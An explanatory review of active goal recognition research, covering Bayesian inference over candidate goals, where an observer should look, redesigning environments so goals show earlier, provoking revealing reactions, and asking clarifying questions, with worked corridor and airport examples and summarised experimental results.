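# Active goal recognition and clarifying questions in large goal spaces

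## Why is watching not always enough to work out someone's goal?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from observations of what it does or says. A robot on an assembly line needs it to hand a human colleague the right part. A security program needs it to tell an intruder who wants data from one who wants to wreck a server, and an assistant that receives a vague instruction needs it before starting work. The agent pursuing the goal is called the actor, and the agent inferring it is called the observer. For most of the field's history, the observer only watched. In active goal recognition, it can also move to where the evidence is, change the situation to reveal the goal, or ask questions.

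Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, describe the task in terms of what the observer has to work with: a set of hypotheses about the goal, a model of how the environment behaves, and a sequence of observations. The hypothesis set holds the goals that the observer currently considers possible. The observer gives each of them a probability, and this distribution is its belief. The belief it starts from, before any evidence, is the prior. For each goal there is also a likelihood: how probable the observed behaviour would be if that goal were the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a goal G and observations O,

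P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) × P(G′)

where the sum runs over every goal G′ in the hypothesis set. A goal gains probability only if the behaviour was more probable under that goal than it was on average across the set. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the field's assumptions, found Bayesian reasoning in every paper they examined that returned probabilities over goals. They also found that researchers usually start from equal priors.

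The likelihood is the harder part because it requires assumptions about how an actor with a given goal would behave. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, assume that an actor is more likely to follow an efficient plan than an inefficient one. For each goal, they use a planning program to find the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that does not. The more efficient the first plan is relative to the second, the higher the likelihood. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals, A to F, without taking a shortest path. The observer favours the wrong goals for most of the walk, even though its calculations are correct. A, B and C are the most probable goals up to the third step, D and C lead after the seventh, and E, the true goal, leads alone only after the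 eleventh.

### Two rooms at the end of a corridor

Suppose an office worker walks down a corridor six steps long. It ends in a fork, with an archive to the left and a meeting room to the right, and the observer has no reason to expect one rather than the other, so the prior is 0.5 for each. The best route to either room runs the whole length of the corridor. A step forward therefore has the same likelihood under both goals, say 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for pausing or turning back. After the first step,

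P(archive | step) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

The second step doesn't change the belief either. After all six steps, the likelihood is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, under each goal, so the belief is still 50/50. Then the worker turns left. If someone going to the archive turns left with probability 0.9, and someone going to the meeting room does so by mistake with probability 0.1, the probability of the archive rises to 0.9.

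Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p runs over the probabilities of the goals. At 50/50 it is exactly 1 bit, which one reliable answer to a yes-or-no question can remove. It stays at 1 bit for the whole corridor, falls to 0.47 bits at the left turn, and would reach zero only if one goal had probability 1. A better prior lowers the entropy from the start. If the observer knows that this worker visits the archive four times out of five, the belief starts at 0.8 for the archive and 0.2 for the meeting room, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The walk down the corridor doesn't change this belief either, and even a right turn at the fork then raises the probability of the meeting room only to 0.69.

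Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about the goal, but not how much that uncertainty matters. The value of an answer depends on the decision it could improve. If both rooms are open and nobody has to prepare anything, the observer loses nothing by not knowing which room is the goal.

The corridor shows the first limit of watching, which is that the evidence can be ambiguous. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) gives an example from an imaginary space station, where an operator opens an access panel and starts a generator. Both actions fit a plan to increase the available power and equally fit a plan to produce oxygen, but producing oxygen also requires starting the oxygen generator. Starting it suggests that the goal is oxygen, while the longer the operator does other things without starting it, the more probable it becomes that the goal is to increase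 the power. An observer who waits can therefore learn even from an action that does not happen, but the actor determines how quickly the evidence arrives.

Watching can leave far more than two possibilities open. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2016) studied students in a virtual chemistry laboratory who had to find out which of four substances react. A student who mixes two of them may be testing the substances in pairs or starting to combine all four in one flask. After seven observed actions, more than 11,000 hypotheses remained on average, and more than 32,000 in some instances. Each hypothesis is a full explanation of the plans behind the actions, including any mistakes, so these figures count explanations rather than goals. Even so, identifying the right one among 11,000 equally probable explanations would take more than 13 bits of information.

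Evidence can also be out of sight. If the corridor bends after the second step and the observer stays at the entrance, it can't see the worker turn left, and its belief stays at 0.5 however well it reasons. Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in *Active Goal Recognition*, simulated this by cutting off observations at a random point when several goals were still possible. After that, the passive observer ruled out no more goals, which they call unsurprising, while an observer that could go and look eventually identified the true goal. Their simulated actors always followed optimal plans, which makes the active observer's task easier than it would be with people.

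An observer may also lose sight of the actor because it has other work to do. Amato and Baisero (2019), in a paper also titled *Active Goal Recognition*, describe a household robot that must clean a bathroom, fetch food and open the correct one of two doors for the person it helps. The robot can see the person only when they are in its line of sight. Amato and Baisero criticise earlier methods for assuming that an observer can watch continuously without giving anything up.

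The evidence may also come too late to act on. Suppose the archive is locked, its door is two steps beyond the fork, and the observer needs the time of three steps to unlock it. After seeing the left turn, the observer is probably right about the goal but can't unlock the door in time. In an example from Shvo and McIlraith, an attacker is fleeing a city by plane, train or bus, and the police can set up only one checkpoint. If the police wait until they see the attacker board a train, they will know the escape route, but it will be too late to set up the checkpoint.

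Researchers were slow to study these limits. The plan recognition problem, the wider task of inferring an actor's plan as well as its goal, goes back at least to a 1978 article by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson. Early systems matched actions against a plan library, a catalogue of goals and the steps that lead to them. After Ramírez and Geffner published *Plan Recognition as Planning* in 2009, planning programs could generate the candidate plans on demand. The observer was passive in both approaches, with scattered exceptions such as the work of Mirsky and colleagues. Amato and Baisero in 2019 and Shvo and McIlraith in 2020 then named active goal recognition and developed its first formal models.

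### What an active observer can do

The least intrusive option is to sense from a better place, such as by walking to the fork or putting a camera there. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) shows why the place matters, using a map with two goals and an observer who can place one monitor. If the best routes to both goals pass through the monitored spot, the monitor will almost certainly go off, and the observer will learn almost nothing. An alarm is more informative on a spot that only one of the routes passes through, because it points to that goal, while silence points to the other. Sensing needs nothing from the actor, who may never know of it, but it can still get in the actor's way. Shvo and McIlraith therefore define a non-intervening observer plan as one that leaves every plan for each candidate goal as feasible as it was before.

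An observer who cannot tell what an opponent intends can also provoke a revealing reaction instead of waiting. Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011) applied this idea to video games in *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*. Their program looks for events it can trigger to which the opponent would respond differently depending on its goal, and picks the one expected to reduce uncertainty (entropy) the most. Over 500 scripted scenarios, it gave the correct goal an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for a passive method. The researchers call the results preliminary, and a provocation sometimes made a wrong hypothesis more probable until later actions corrected it.

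The setting can also be changed before the actor arrives. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) proposed measuring a setting by its worst-case distinctiveness, the longest stretch of an optimal path that an actor can cover without revealing its goal, and then altering the setting to shorten that stretch. In the corridor, it is six steps. A partition down the middle, with a separate lane to each room, would reduce it to zero. The actor does not have to cooperate, but its response to the change has to depend on its goal. If a worker walks around an obstacle the same way whichever room comes next, the observer learns nothing about the goal.

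Asking is the quickest of the three when it works. If the observer asks "Are you going to the archive?" before the first step and the actor answers truthfully, the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. Asking also requires the most of the actor, who must hear and understand the question, know the answer, and be willing to give it honestly. If the answer is right only 95% of the time, about 0.29 bits remain. Mirsky and colleagues let the observer ask whether one candidate plan matches what the student intends, because asking for the whole plan takes time and invites errors. They also warn that each interruption may disturb the student's learning.

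### Unaware, cooperative and deceptive actors

How well behaviour indicates a goal depends on whether the actor knows about the observer and what it wants the observer to believe. Goldman and colleagues credit Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with distinguishing keyhole recognition, in which the observer simply watches an actor going about its business, from intended recognition, in which the actor cooperates and means its actions to be understood. Masters and Vered list deception as a third type, in which the actor hides its goal or feigns another.

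In the corridor, an unaware worker drifts to either side for no reason, so the observer learns nothing from which wall the worker is nearer to. A cooperative worker going to the archive keeps to the left wall from the start. If the observer expects that, and gives "left wall" a likelihood of 0.8 under the archive and 0.2 under the meeting room, the belief in the archive reaches 0.8 on the first step. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call this legible planning, which means making the plan that most clearly distinguishes its goal from the other candidates to the observer. The most legible plan need not be the optimal one. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* reports experiments by Berkovitz (2018) in which people often recognised a goal quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and took longer over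 optimal motion. These results are a problem for any likelihood based only on plan cost.

A deceptive worker heading for the archive hugs the right wall and turns left at the last moment. An observer who assumes the worker is cooperative lowers the archive's probability to 0.2, which is less accurate than the initial 50/50 belief. An observer who suspects a trick can disregard the choice of wall, but that only restores the 50/50 belief. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, compute some plans that make the goal clear to a friendly observer and others that keep several goals consistent with everything a hostile observer sees. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extends this to plans that do both at once.

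The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of methods assumed the actor was unaware of being observed, and Zhang and colleagues still made this assumption in 2025. It is safest when the observer only senses, preferably from a place the actor does not know about. If the observer provokes the actor to see the reaction, an actor who recognises the provocation can fake that reaction. Once the observer asks a question, the actor knows about the observer, and if the actor lies, the answer may be useless.

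### "Clean up the project folder"

Words are a form of behaviour too, and they can also leave a person's goal ambiguous. Suppose a person tells an AI assistant, "Clean up the project folder." This person is both the assistant's principal, meaning the person it acts for, and the actor whose goal it has to infer. The principal may want the assistant to delete temporary and duplicate files, sort loose files into subfolders, move finished work to an archive, or make the folder presentable for a colleague who is taking over. Someone with any of these goals might well have used the same words. If the four goals are equally probable given the instruction, the assistant still has 2 bits of uncertainty about which one the principal has.

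Waiting will not help much, since the principal has finished speaking and moved on to something else. The most useful evidence, the principal's reaction to a missing draft, would come only after the assistant had deleted it. But the assistant can take all three kinds of action. It can check the folder for file dates, names and notes without involving the principal. It can reorganise a copy and see what the principal accepts or undoes. Or it can ask the principal, who wants to be understood but delegated the job to save time.

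However, the list of four goals is the assistant's guess. The principal may have meant something else, such as freeing disk space before tonight's backup, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list.

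## Where should an observer look when the actor says nothing?

Suppose the list of possible goals is complete and the observer may not question or obstruct the actor. The observer can still choose where and when to look, though looking takes time from its other work. Three formal models, published between 2019 and 2025, treat this choice quite differently.

### Looking when there is other work to do

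Amato and Baisero model the observer's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of choices based on its belief about a hidden state. After each action, the agent receives a reward or penalty and an observation that may reveal something about the new state. A policy gives an action for every belief the agent might hold, and solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

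In their version, a state consists of the observer's own situation, the actor's situation and the actor's goal. The observer always knows its own situation, glimpses the actor's only at certain moments, and has to infer the goal. It can take task actions to do its own work, observation actions to look at the actor, and decision actions to commit to an answer about the goal, for instance by opening a door for the actor. Each action has its own cost or reward. The actor's goal stays fixed, and the actor keeps moving whatever the observer does.

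The first test takes place in a corridor with 21 doors, one of which is randomly chosen as the actor's goal. The actor walks to that door and waits until the observer opens it by remote control. The observer gains 10 points for each step it spends working and loses 2 for each look at the actor's position. It gains 100 for opening the right door while the actor is standing there and loses 100 for any other attempt to open a door. Since the observer can do only one thing per step, looking instead of working leaves it 12 points worse off.

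How much the observer learns for those 12 points depends on when it looks. Suppose the actor starts in the middle and moves one position per step. With 21 equally probable doors, the observer starts with 4.39 bits of uncertainty. A look after one step shows little more than the actor's direction and leaves 3.16 bits on average. After five steps, an actor that has covered fewer than five positions must have reached its door, so a look leaves only 1.48 bits on average. A look after ten steps leaves none. In line with this, the policy that Amato and Baisero computed has the observer work for the first few steps and then look. If the actor is waiting at a door, the observer opens that door. Otherwise, the observer goes back to work and checks again later.

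The second test takes place in a room with walls and four stations. The actor visits all four, and its goal is the last one, where it needs help. The observer has no separate action for looking. It sees the actor only when there is a clear line of sight between them, and there is none from the observer's workplace. Under the computed policy, the observer works until the actor must be nearing its last station, then goes to find it.

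Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the corridor policy earned 205.3 points on average. An observer that only worked earned 157.1, and one that did no work and concentrated on the actor earned 68.1. An observer that could see the actor's position at every step without penalty earned 223.1. In the room, the corresponding figures were 102.8, 72.5, 53.3 and 104.6. The constant view therefore added about 18 points in the corridor and 2 in the room. The best policy also reduced the entropy of the goal belief more slowly than the policy that did no work, because it put off looking until the information was about to be useful.

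These results, which Amato and Baisero call a proof of concept, depend on payoffs they set by hand and on an actor that moves predictably towards its goal. Size is a more serious obstacle. The corridor has 462 states and the room 6,084, and the standard solver they used, SARSOP, failed on versions with more than about 6,000. The number of states in the corridor grows roughly with the square of the number of doors, so 77 doors would be too many. They expected solvers that plan only from the current belief, rather than for every belief in advance, to handle problems orders of magnitude larger.

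### Tests and landmarks

Shvo and McIlraith do not use probabilities or costs. Their observer keeps a set of goals that are still possible and uses tests to try to narrow it to one. A test is a sensing action together with the conditions that must hold before the observer can carry it out. In their example of the attacker fleeing by plane, train or bus, the police also have a drone. One test is to check whether the attacker is at the zoo, which requires the drone to be there first.

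A test result refutes a goal if no plan for that goal, however roundabout, fits everything observed so far. For example, learning that all roads to the airport are blocked refutes the goal of catching a plane. A result confirms a goal if at least one optimal plan for it fits the observations. This is weaker than "confirm" in ordinary speech, because one result can confirm several goals. The observer drops every goal that the result refutes or fails to confirm. If the zoo lies on a best route to the airport and on no best route to either station, a sighting at the zoo leaves only the airport. The sighting doesn't refute the goal of catching a train, because an attacker heading for the train could have made a detour. The observer drops that goal only because it assumes that attackers take the best route.

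To find a promising test without comparing every plan for every goal, Shvo and McIlraith use landmarks. A landmark for a goal is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that achieves the goal. Passive recognisers use landmarks too. As *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, a program extracts the landmarks of each goal once, at considerable cost, and afterwards cheaply counts which ones the actor has reached. An active observer can go and check a landmark itself. The best one to check, on this approach, is the one that the fewest goals share. In the example, every route to the airport passes the library, which is not a landmark for either station. The procedure then runs as follows:

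1. The observer extracts the landmarks of every candidate goal and picks those that the fewest goals share.
2. It gives a planning program the task of bringing about a situation in which it observes one of these landmarks. The answer is a short plan, such as flying the drone to the library and looking.
3. It carries out the plan and adds the result to its observations.
4. An ordinary passive recogniser works out which goals remain, and the cycle starts again.

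Before step 2, the observer also removes any of its own actions that would make a landmark true or false. Otherwise, the planner may "rule out" a goal by making it impossible.

The rule of picking the landmark shared by the fewest goals favours tests whose best result is very informative over tests that are informative on average. If there are 15 equally probable goals and a perfectly reliable test, a positive result that singles out one goal has a 1 in 15 chance of occurring, and the expected information gain (the average fall in entropy) is 0.35 bits. If a positive result points to a group of seven goals instead, the expected gain is almost 1 bit. Shvo and McIlraith note that an observer with probabilities for the possible goals could choose tests that maximise information gain.

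The planning in step 2 can be extremely hard in the worst case. When the observer doesn't know the full initial state and has sensing actions, deciding whether a suitable plan exists is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. This is because the planner has to work with sets of possible states. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states, but 2¹⁰²⁴ different sets of states, a number with 309 digits. In the experiments, however, each plan had to check only one landmark, and the planner always finished in under three seconds.

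### Measuring how early the observer gets it right

Since a correct answer may come too late to act on, researchers score recognisers by convergence, which measures how much of the episode remains when the observer settles on the correct goal. An observer that does so after 4 of 20 observations scores 80%, and one that never does scores zero. In the office corridor, where the worker turns left on the seventh step and reaches the archive on the eighth, a passive observer that needs 80% confidence before settling on a goal can score at most 1/8. Only the experimenter can calculate the score, because the observer doesn't know the true goal and so cannot tell whether it has converged on the right answer.

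Shvo and McIlraith compared an active and a passive observer in seven domains, with 15 problems in each. Both observers used the same recogniser and received the same growing sequence of observations, but the active observer could also run its own tests.

| Domain | Average number of goals | Average number of observations | Convergence, active | Convergence, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | 15 | 11.5 | 79.4% | 66.3% |
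| Grid | 7.5 | 19.2 | 51.7% | 40.2% |
| Logistics | 10 | 18.7 | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Terrorist | 6 | 7.3 | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| Depots | 8.5 | 24.1 | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| DWR (dock-worker robots) | 6.5 | 38.6 | 65.9% | 44.1% |
| Zenotravel (air travel) | 7.5 | 13.3 | 73.2% | 62.7% |

The active observer converged earlier in every domain. In DWR, where it could inspect warehouse logs, it needed roughly 13 of the 39 observations, compared with 22 for the passive observer. In the terrorist domain, the difference was less than half an observation. The active observer can rule out wrong goals much faster than one would expect from the averages. In the grid, after 20% of the observations, it had about 10% of the wrong goals left, while the passive observer had about 80%.

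The comparison favors the active observer, though, because its tests add to the evidence the passive observer already has, and the score ignores the time needed to plan and carry them out. In DWR, an active round took 4.6 seconds of computing and a passive one 0.98, and a real drone would also need time to fly. Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge that the active observer may not be earlier once this time is counted. When the tested landmark belonged to the true goal, the simulation also chose at random whether the observer found it, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a sensor would arrive at the right moment.

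Because the simulated actors always followed optimal plans, neither observer could drop the true goal by mistake. If a person stops for coffee on the way, a rule that drops every goal without a matching optimal plan could discard the right one. A set of remaining goals also doesn't show whether a discarded goal was impossible or only improbable. Shvo and McIlraith suggest keeping probabilities where the actor or the sensors are unreliable.

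### Seeing nothing is also evidence

The 2025 model by Zhang and colleagues does use probabilities, and its observer has no task other than recognising the actor's goal. The observer holds a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of the actor's position and goal. It needs to track both because a sighting, or the lack of one, is direct evidence about the actor's position but only indirect evidence about the goal.

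The belief changes in two steps. First, the observer predicts where the actor has moved. For each goal g, it takes every position s′ where the actor might have been and asks how probable a move from there to s would be under that goal:

predicted(s, g) = Σ P(s | s′, g) × previous(s′, g)

where the sum runs over s′. Then it corrects the prediction with what it has just observed, o, from its own position u:

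new(s, g) = P(o | s, u) × predicted(s, g) / P(o)

Here P(o) is the total probability of the observation across all combinations, so that the new belief adds up to 1. Summing over the positions gives the probability of each goal.

"I did not see the actor" is an observation like any other in this calculation. Take the map described earlier, with two goals and a single monitor to place. Call the goals green and purple, and give each a prior of 0.5. Suppose an actor heading for green passes a certain cell with probability 0.8, and one heading for purple passes it with probability 0.1. If a monitor there goes off,

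P(green | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

If the actor has had time to pass and the monitor stays silent,

P(green | silence) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

so purple rises to 0.82. Silence is the more probable outcome here, at 55%, so an observer who ignores it throws away most of its chances to learn. On a cell that both routes share, where the monitor goes off with probability 0.95 whichever goal is true, the belief stays at 0.5 after an alarm and after silence.

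How much an observer can learn from silence depends on the timing and on the sensor's reliability. If the monitored cell is four steps from the start, silence after two steps is certain under both goals, so it doesn't change the probability of either. The joint belief accounts for this because it still places the actor on the way. If the monitor misses half of those who pass, silence lowers the probability of green only to 0.39.

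To compare possible actions, the observer needs a number for how good a belief is. Ideally this would be the probability it gives to the true goal, but it doesn't know which goal that is. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the expected value under the observer's own belief. With probability b(g) the true goal is g, in which case the observer is giving it probability b(g), so the expected value is

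R = Σ b(g)²

R is 0.5 when the two goals are equally likely and reaches 1 only when one goal is certain. In the monitor example, R is 0.80 after an alarm and 0.70 after silence. The average for the informative cell, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.75, while the shared cell leaves R at 0.5. If the observer ignored silence, the informative cell's average would be only 0.64.

### Finding an actor who is out of sight

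Unlike a fixed monitor, a moving observer has to choose a sequence of positions, and a step that reveals nothing may lead to one that reveals a lot. Calculating the best sequence exactly would mean following every possible action, observation and resulting belief, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples these possibilities. Starting from the current belief, the program picks an action, draws a goal and a position for the actor at random according to the belief, works out what the observer would then see, and updates the belief as if the observer had seen it. It repeats this for further steps, then returns to the start and tries again, spending more of its attempts on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After 100 simulations, the observer takes the action with the best average result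 and plans again from its new belief.

The tests used grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells with obstacles. The observer could see a 5 × 5 block of cells in front of it. It started 3 or 5 cells from the actor, except in the hard condition, where it started 7 cells away on the small grid and 10 on the large one. The actor minimised travel costs that only it knew, so its route could look inefficient to the observer. Each of the six settings had 50 tasks, with three candidate goals per task. The observer succeeded if its final probability for the true goal was above 0.5.

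The experiments compared tree search with three other methods. The passive baseline moved at random and learned only from sightings. "Search and follow" looked for the actor and then trailed it, but it also ignored what could be inferred from not seeing the actor. The greedy observer used the joint belief and always moved towards the actor's most probable position, without planning ahead.

| Observer | Small, easy | Small, normal | Small, hard | Large, easy | Large, normal | Large, hard |
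|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, random moves | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Search and follow | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Greedy | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tree search | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With three goals, the passive observer's success rate was 0.12, lower than guessing would give, because an observer that never finds the actor keeps a belief of one third for each goal, which counts as a failure. Its average final probability for the true goal was 0.40, slightly better than the one third it would have had with no evidence.

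Much of the improvement comes from better inference, not just from chasing the actor. Search and follow also pursues the actor, but on the hard large grid it succeeded in 16% of tasks, compared with 60% for the greedy observer. The greedy observer also uses its joint belief to estimate where an unseen actor is likely to be. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of inference more directly by running both kinds on the same observations. The joint belief converged earlier in every setting, whichever observer had collected them.

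Planning ahead with tree search beat the greedy observer only on the large easy grid, by three tasks out of 50. On the hard large grid, it succeeded half as often as the greedy observer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search was too shallow. The observer's belief sharpens strongly only when it sees the actor, and on large grids the search looked just four steps ahead on average. With the actor ten cells away and a view of about five cells, the observer may need more than four steps to see the actor, so its simulated futures may not include a sighting. The greedy observer doesn't need to foresee a sighting because it walks towards the place where one is most likely.

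Shallow search may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also gave tree search the greedy observer's measure, the distance to the actor's most probable position, and it still did worse than the greedy observer. That distance can change with every step, so even a short search should detect those changes. Noise in estimates from only 100 simulations may also account for some of the gap. The result shows only that this amount of planning did worse than a good rule of thumb that relies on knowing the domain.

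### How far the models have scaled

All of these experiments used short lists of goals. The 2025 study had three per task, and the domains in the 2020 study averaged between 6 and 15. The longest single list, the 21 doors in Amato and Baisero's corridor, amounts to less than 4.4 bits of uncertainty.

Predicting how the actor would behave under each goal, and working out which view would separate the goals, is harder than storing a longer list of them. On a 20 × 20 grid with four directions to face, the joint belief has at most 4,800 entries for three goals and 160,000 for a hundred, which a computer can easily hold. But a search with 100 simulations, which draws each of three equally probable goals about 33 times, would draw each of a hundred only about once. With those simulations spread over four possible moves, the search could hardly tell a good move from a bad one.

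*Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to the 2025 study, extends the model of the actor instead. It adds four hidden types of behaviour, such as a dislike of walking near walls, and the observer infers the type along with the goal. The paper also tries replacing parts of the observer with trained models, on 1,535 test tasks and grids of up to 15 × 15 cells. When the observer always trusted a vision-language model's predictions of the actor's next move, average convergence fell in all nine combinations of grid size and distance. When the observer used only the model's confident predictions, convergence was about as good as with the hand-written model, and sometimes slightly better. An observer policy learned by trial and error did best on the largest grid when the actor started far away, with a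 convergence of 23% compared with 19% for the hand-written version. The paper reports no tests with larger goal sets.

Passive recognisers can already handle far more hypotheses. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) covers the case where the observer must work out which agents form a team as well as what each team wants. Four teams with ten possible goals each already give 10,000 combinations. The method scores each team's goals separately and skips any combination that could not make the list of the best few. Apart from ties, it returns the same list as an exhaustive search. It still needs a list of candidate goals for each team, and it only ranks explanations of what the observer has seen. To choose where to look next, an observer would also have to predict how each possible sighting would change that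 ranking.

Another passive method, *WoRD* (2026), also assumes a finite set of goals known to the observer, but it highlights a problem that active observers share. While the best routes to several goals coincide, an observer should spread its belief across all of them. A recogniser that commits to one of these goals too early may turn out to be right, and a score that checks only its top answer won't reveal that its confidence was unfounded. Committing too early also leaves an active observer with no reason to go and look for more evidence.

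## May the observer change the situation so that the goal shows?

When the best routes to several goals coincide, a better viewpoint doesn't help, because the actor hasn't yet done anything that distinguishes the goals. The observer can instead change the routes (before the actor arrives or while it is moving) or do something the actor has to react to. These interventions can produce evidence sooner, but can also get in the actor's way.

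### Closing a passage before the actor arrives

The office corridor had a worst-case distinctiveness of six steps, and a partition reduced it to zero. To define the measure exactly, Keren and colleagues call a path non-distinctive if it is the beginning of an optimal path to at least two different goals. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such path:

wcd = max |π|, where π runs over all non-distinctive paths

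Their example is an airport with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Suppose both gates are four steps ahead of the entrance, with one gate two steps to the left and the other two steps to the right. The shortest route to either gate takes six steps, and since a passenger can take those steps in any order, there are 15 shortest routes to each. In the worst case, a passenger takes all the forward steps first and reveals nothing until the fifth step, so the wcd is 4. Passengers who choose among their shortest routes at random take 1.33 forward steps on average before they turn.

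A barrier directly in front of the entrance forces the first step to be sideways. Passengers who take a shortest route must then step towards their own gate at once, so the wcd falls to 0. The barrier removes 10 of the 15 shortest routes to each gate, but the other 5 are still six steps long. Keren and colleagues require that no change lengthen the shortest route to any goal on the list. Among the changes that reduce the wcd the most, they pick the one that removes the fewest actions.

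A planning program can find the wcd without listing every route. It plans for two imaginary walkers, one for each goal, and subtracts a small amount from their combined step count for every step they take together. In the airport this amount is less than a sixth of a step, so even the total subtracted can't make up for a detour. The joint plan with the lowest resulting count keeps the walkers together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the point where they separate gives the wcd. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result, which means 6 pairs for four goals and 4,950 for a hundred.

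Often, no useful change was available. Keren and colleagues gave their search 30 minutes per problem in four planning domains. It reduced the wcd in 47% of the problems in one grid domain, 21% in a second grid domain, 14% in logistics and 9% in a domain where the actor stacks blocks into words. The average reduction was about 3.4 steps in the first three domains and one step in the last. In the second grid domain, the search finished in 95% of the problems, so time was not the main obstacle. In most of them, it found no passage to close that would reduce the wcd without making some goal take more steps to reach.

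The guarantee also depends on the actor behaving optimally, its actions having predictable results, and the observer seeing all of them. A passenger who steps left to read a sign before going to the right-hand gate would immediately mislead the observer.

### Changing the route while the actor is moving

*Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) has the observer make these changes after the actor has set out. In its example, a toddler runs towards a sand pit and a dangerous slide that lie in the same direction. A designer could have built a wall between them beforehand. Without one, the caregiver can step into the middle of the path, so that the child has to go left or right.

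In their model, the observer and the actor take turns, and each immediately sees what the other has done. The observer may alter the setting, for instance by blocking a cell next to it, but it must leave at least one route of the original cost to every goal the actor may still be pursuing. Timing affects which change is best. In one of their examples, the observer must choose which of two cells in a passage to block. Blocking the nearer cell would force the actor to turn sooner, but the actor would reach that cell first, so an observer that accounts for timing goes to the farther one.

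Gall and colleagues also found the wcd a poor guide to which passage to close first. If closing a passage would reveal one of three goals after a single step but the other two would still share a long path, the wcd does not change. They prefer to minimise the expected fraction of the route that the actor has completed when the observer recognises the goal.

Suppose one goal is three steps away and another is four. For each, half of the best routes reveal the goal after one step and the other half after three. On average, an actor heading for the near goal has completed ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1, or two-thirds, of its route when the observer recognises the goal. For the far goal, the figure is ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 3/4, or one-half. Closing the late-revealing routes would reduce these fractions to one-third and one-quarter. Recognition comes earlier by the same number of steps for both goals, but the fraction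 falls more for the near goal. Without the closure, the actor could also reach the near goal before the observer recognised it.

To choose an intervention, the program simulates its own possible moves and the actor's possible replies, turn by turn, until only one goal fits. It treats all optimal plans for a goal as equally likely, so the likelihood of a step is the fraction of those plans that begin with it. In the airport without the barrier, a first step forward has a likelihood of 10/15 under both goals, while a step to the left has 5/15 if the goal is the left-hand gate and zero if it is the other. The program averages over the actor's replies, on the assumption that the actor is not working against it. At its own turns, it takes the move with the best expected score.

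The experiments used grids with two to four goals and measured computing time, not how much earlier the observer recognised the goal. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of turns the program looked ahead, and the published curves stop at five turns. If the observer has four possible moves per turn and the actor has two, there are 32,768 possible sequences over five turns and more than a billion over ten. Gall and colleagues call the algorithm impractical for large domains and suggest sampling the possibilities instead.

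Full observability is the other major restriction. An observer that loses sight of the actor doesn't know which routes the actor can still take, so it can't tell which passage to block. Shvo and McIlraith's observer can go and look for an actor it cannot see, but its plans don't account for the time that passes while it does so. Neither model covers an observer that must find the actor and decide in time which passage to close.

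### Provoking a reaction

An observer can block a route, which removes some of the actor's choices, or leave those choices open and create an event that actors with different goals would respond to differently. Shvo and McIlraith trace the second approach to Kabanza and colleagues, who in 2010 proposed provoking opponents in real-time strategy games. As far as Shvo and McIlraith know, that proposal was never implemented.

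A year later, Bisson and colleagues presented a tested version. It describes each of the opponent's behaviours as a set of states, with events that make the opponent switch between them, so the program can simulate the reaction to each possible provocation. It waits unless the program's initial uncertainty is high enough and the provocation is expected to reduce entropy by enough.

The program gave the correct goal a higher probability than the passive method did, and recognised goals earlier, by roughly 20% of the opponent's plan. But the opponents were scripts built from five artificial behaviours that began in very similar ways. This setup favours provocation, because watching reveals little at first and a script can't detect a trick. The program also evaluated only the immediate reaction, not whether a provocation would leave the observer open to attack.

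Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied the same principle to a self-driving car that needs to know whether another driver is attentive or distracted. That is a state of the driver, not a goal, but they expect the method to work for goals too. The car scores a possible manoeuvre by

H(current belief) − H(next belief) + λ × ordinary driving reward

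where H is entropy, and λ sets how much normal driving counts, including avoiding collisions. The car doesn't know how the driver will react, so it takes the expected score under its current belief.

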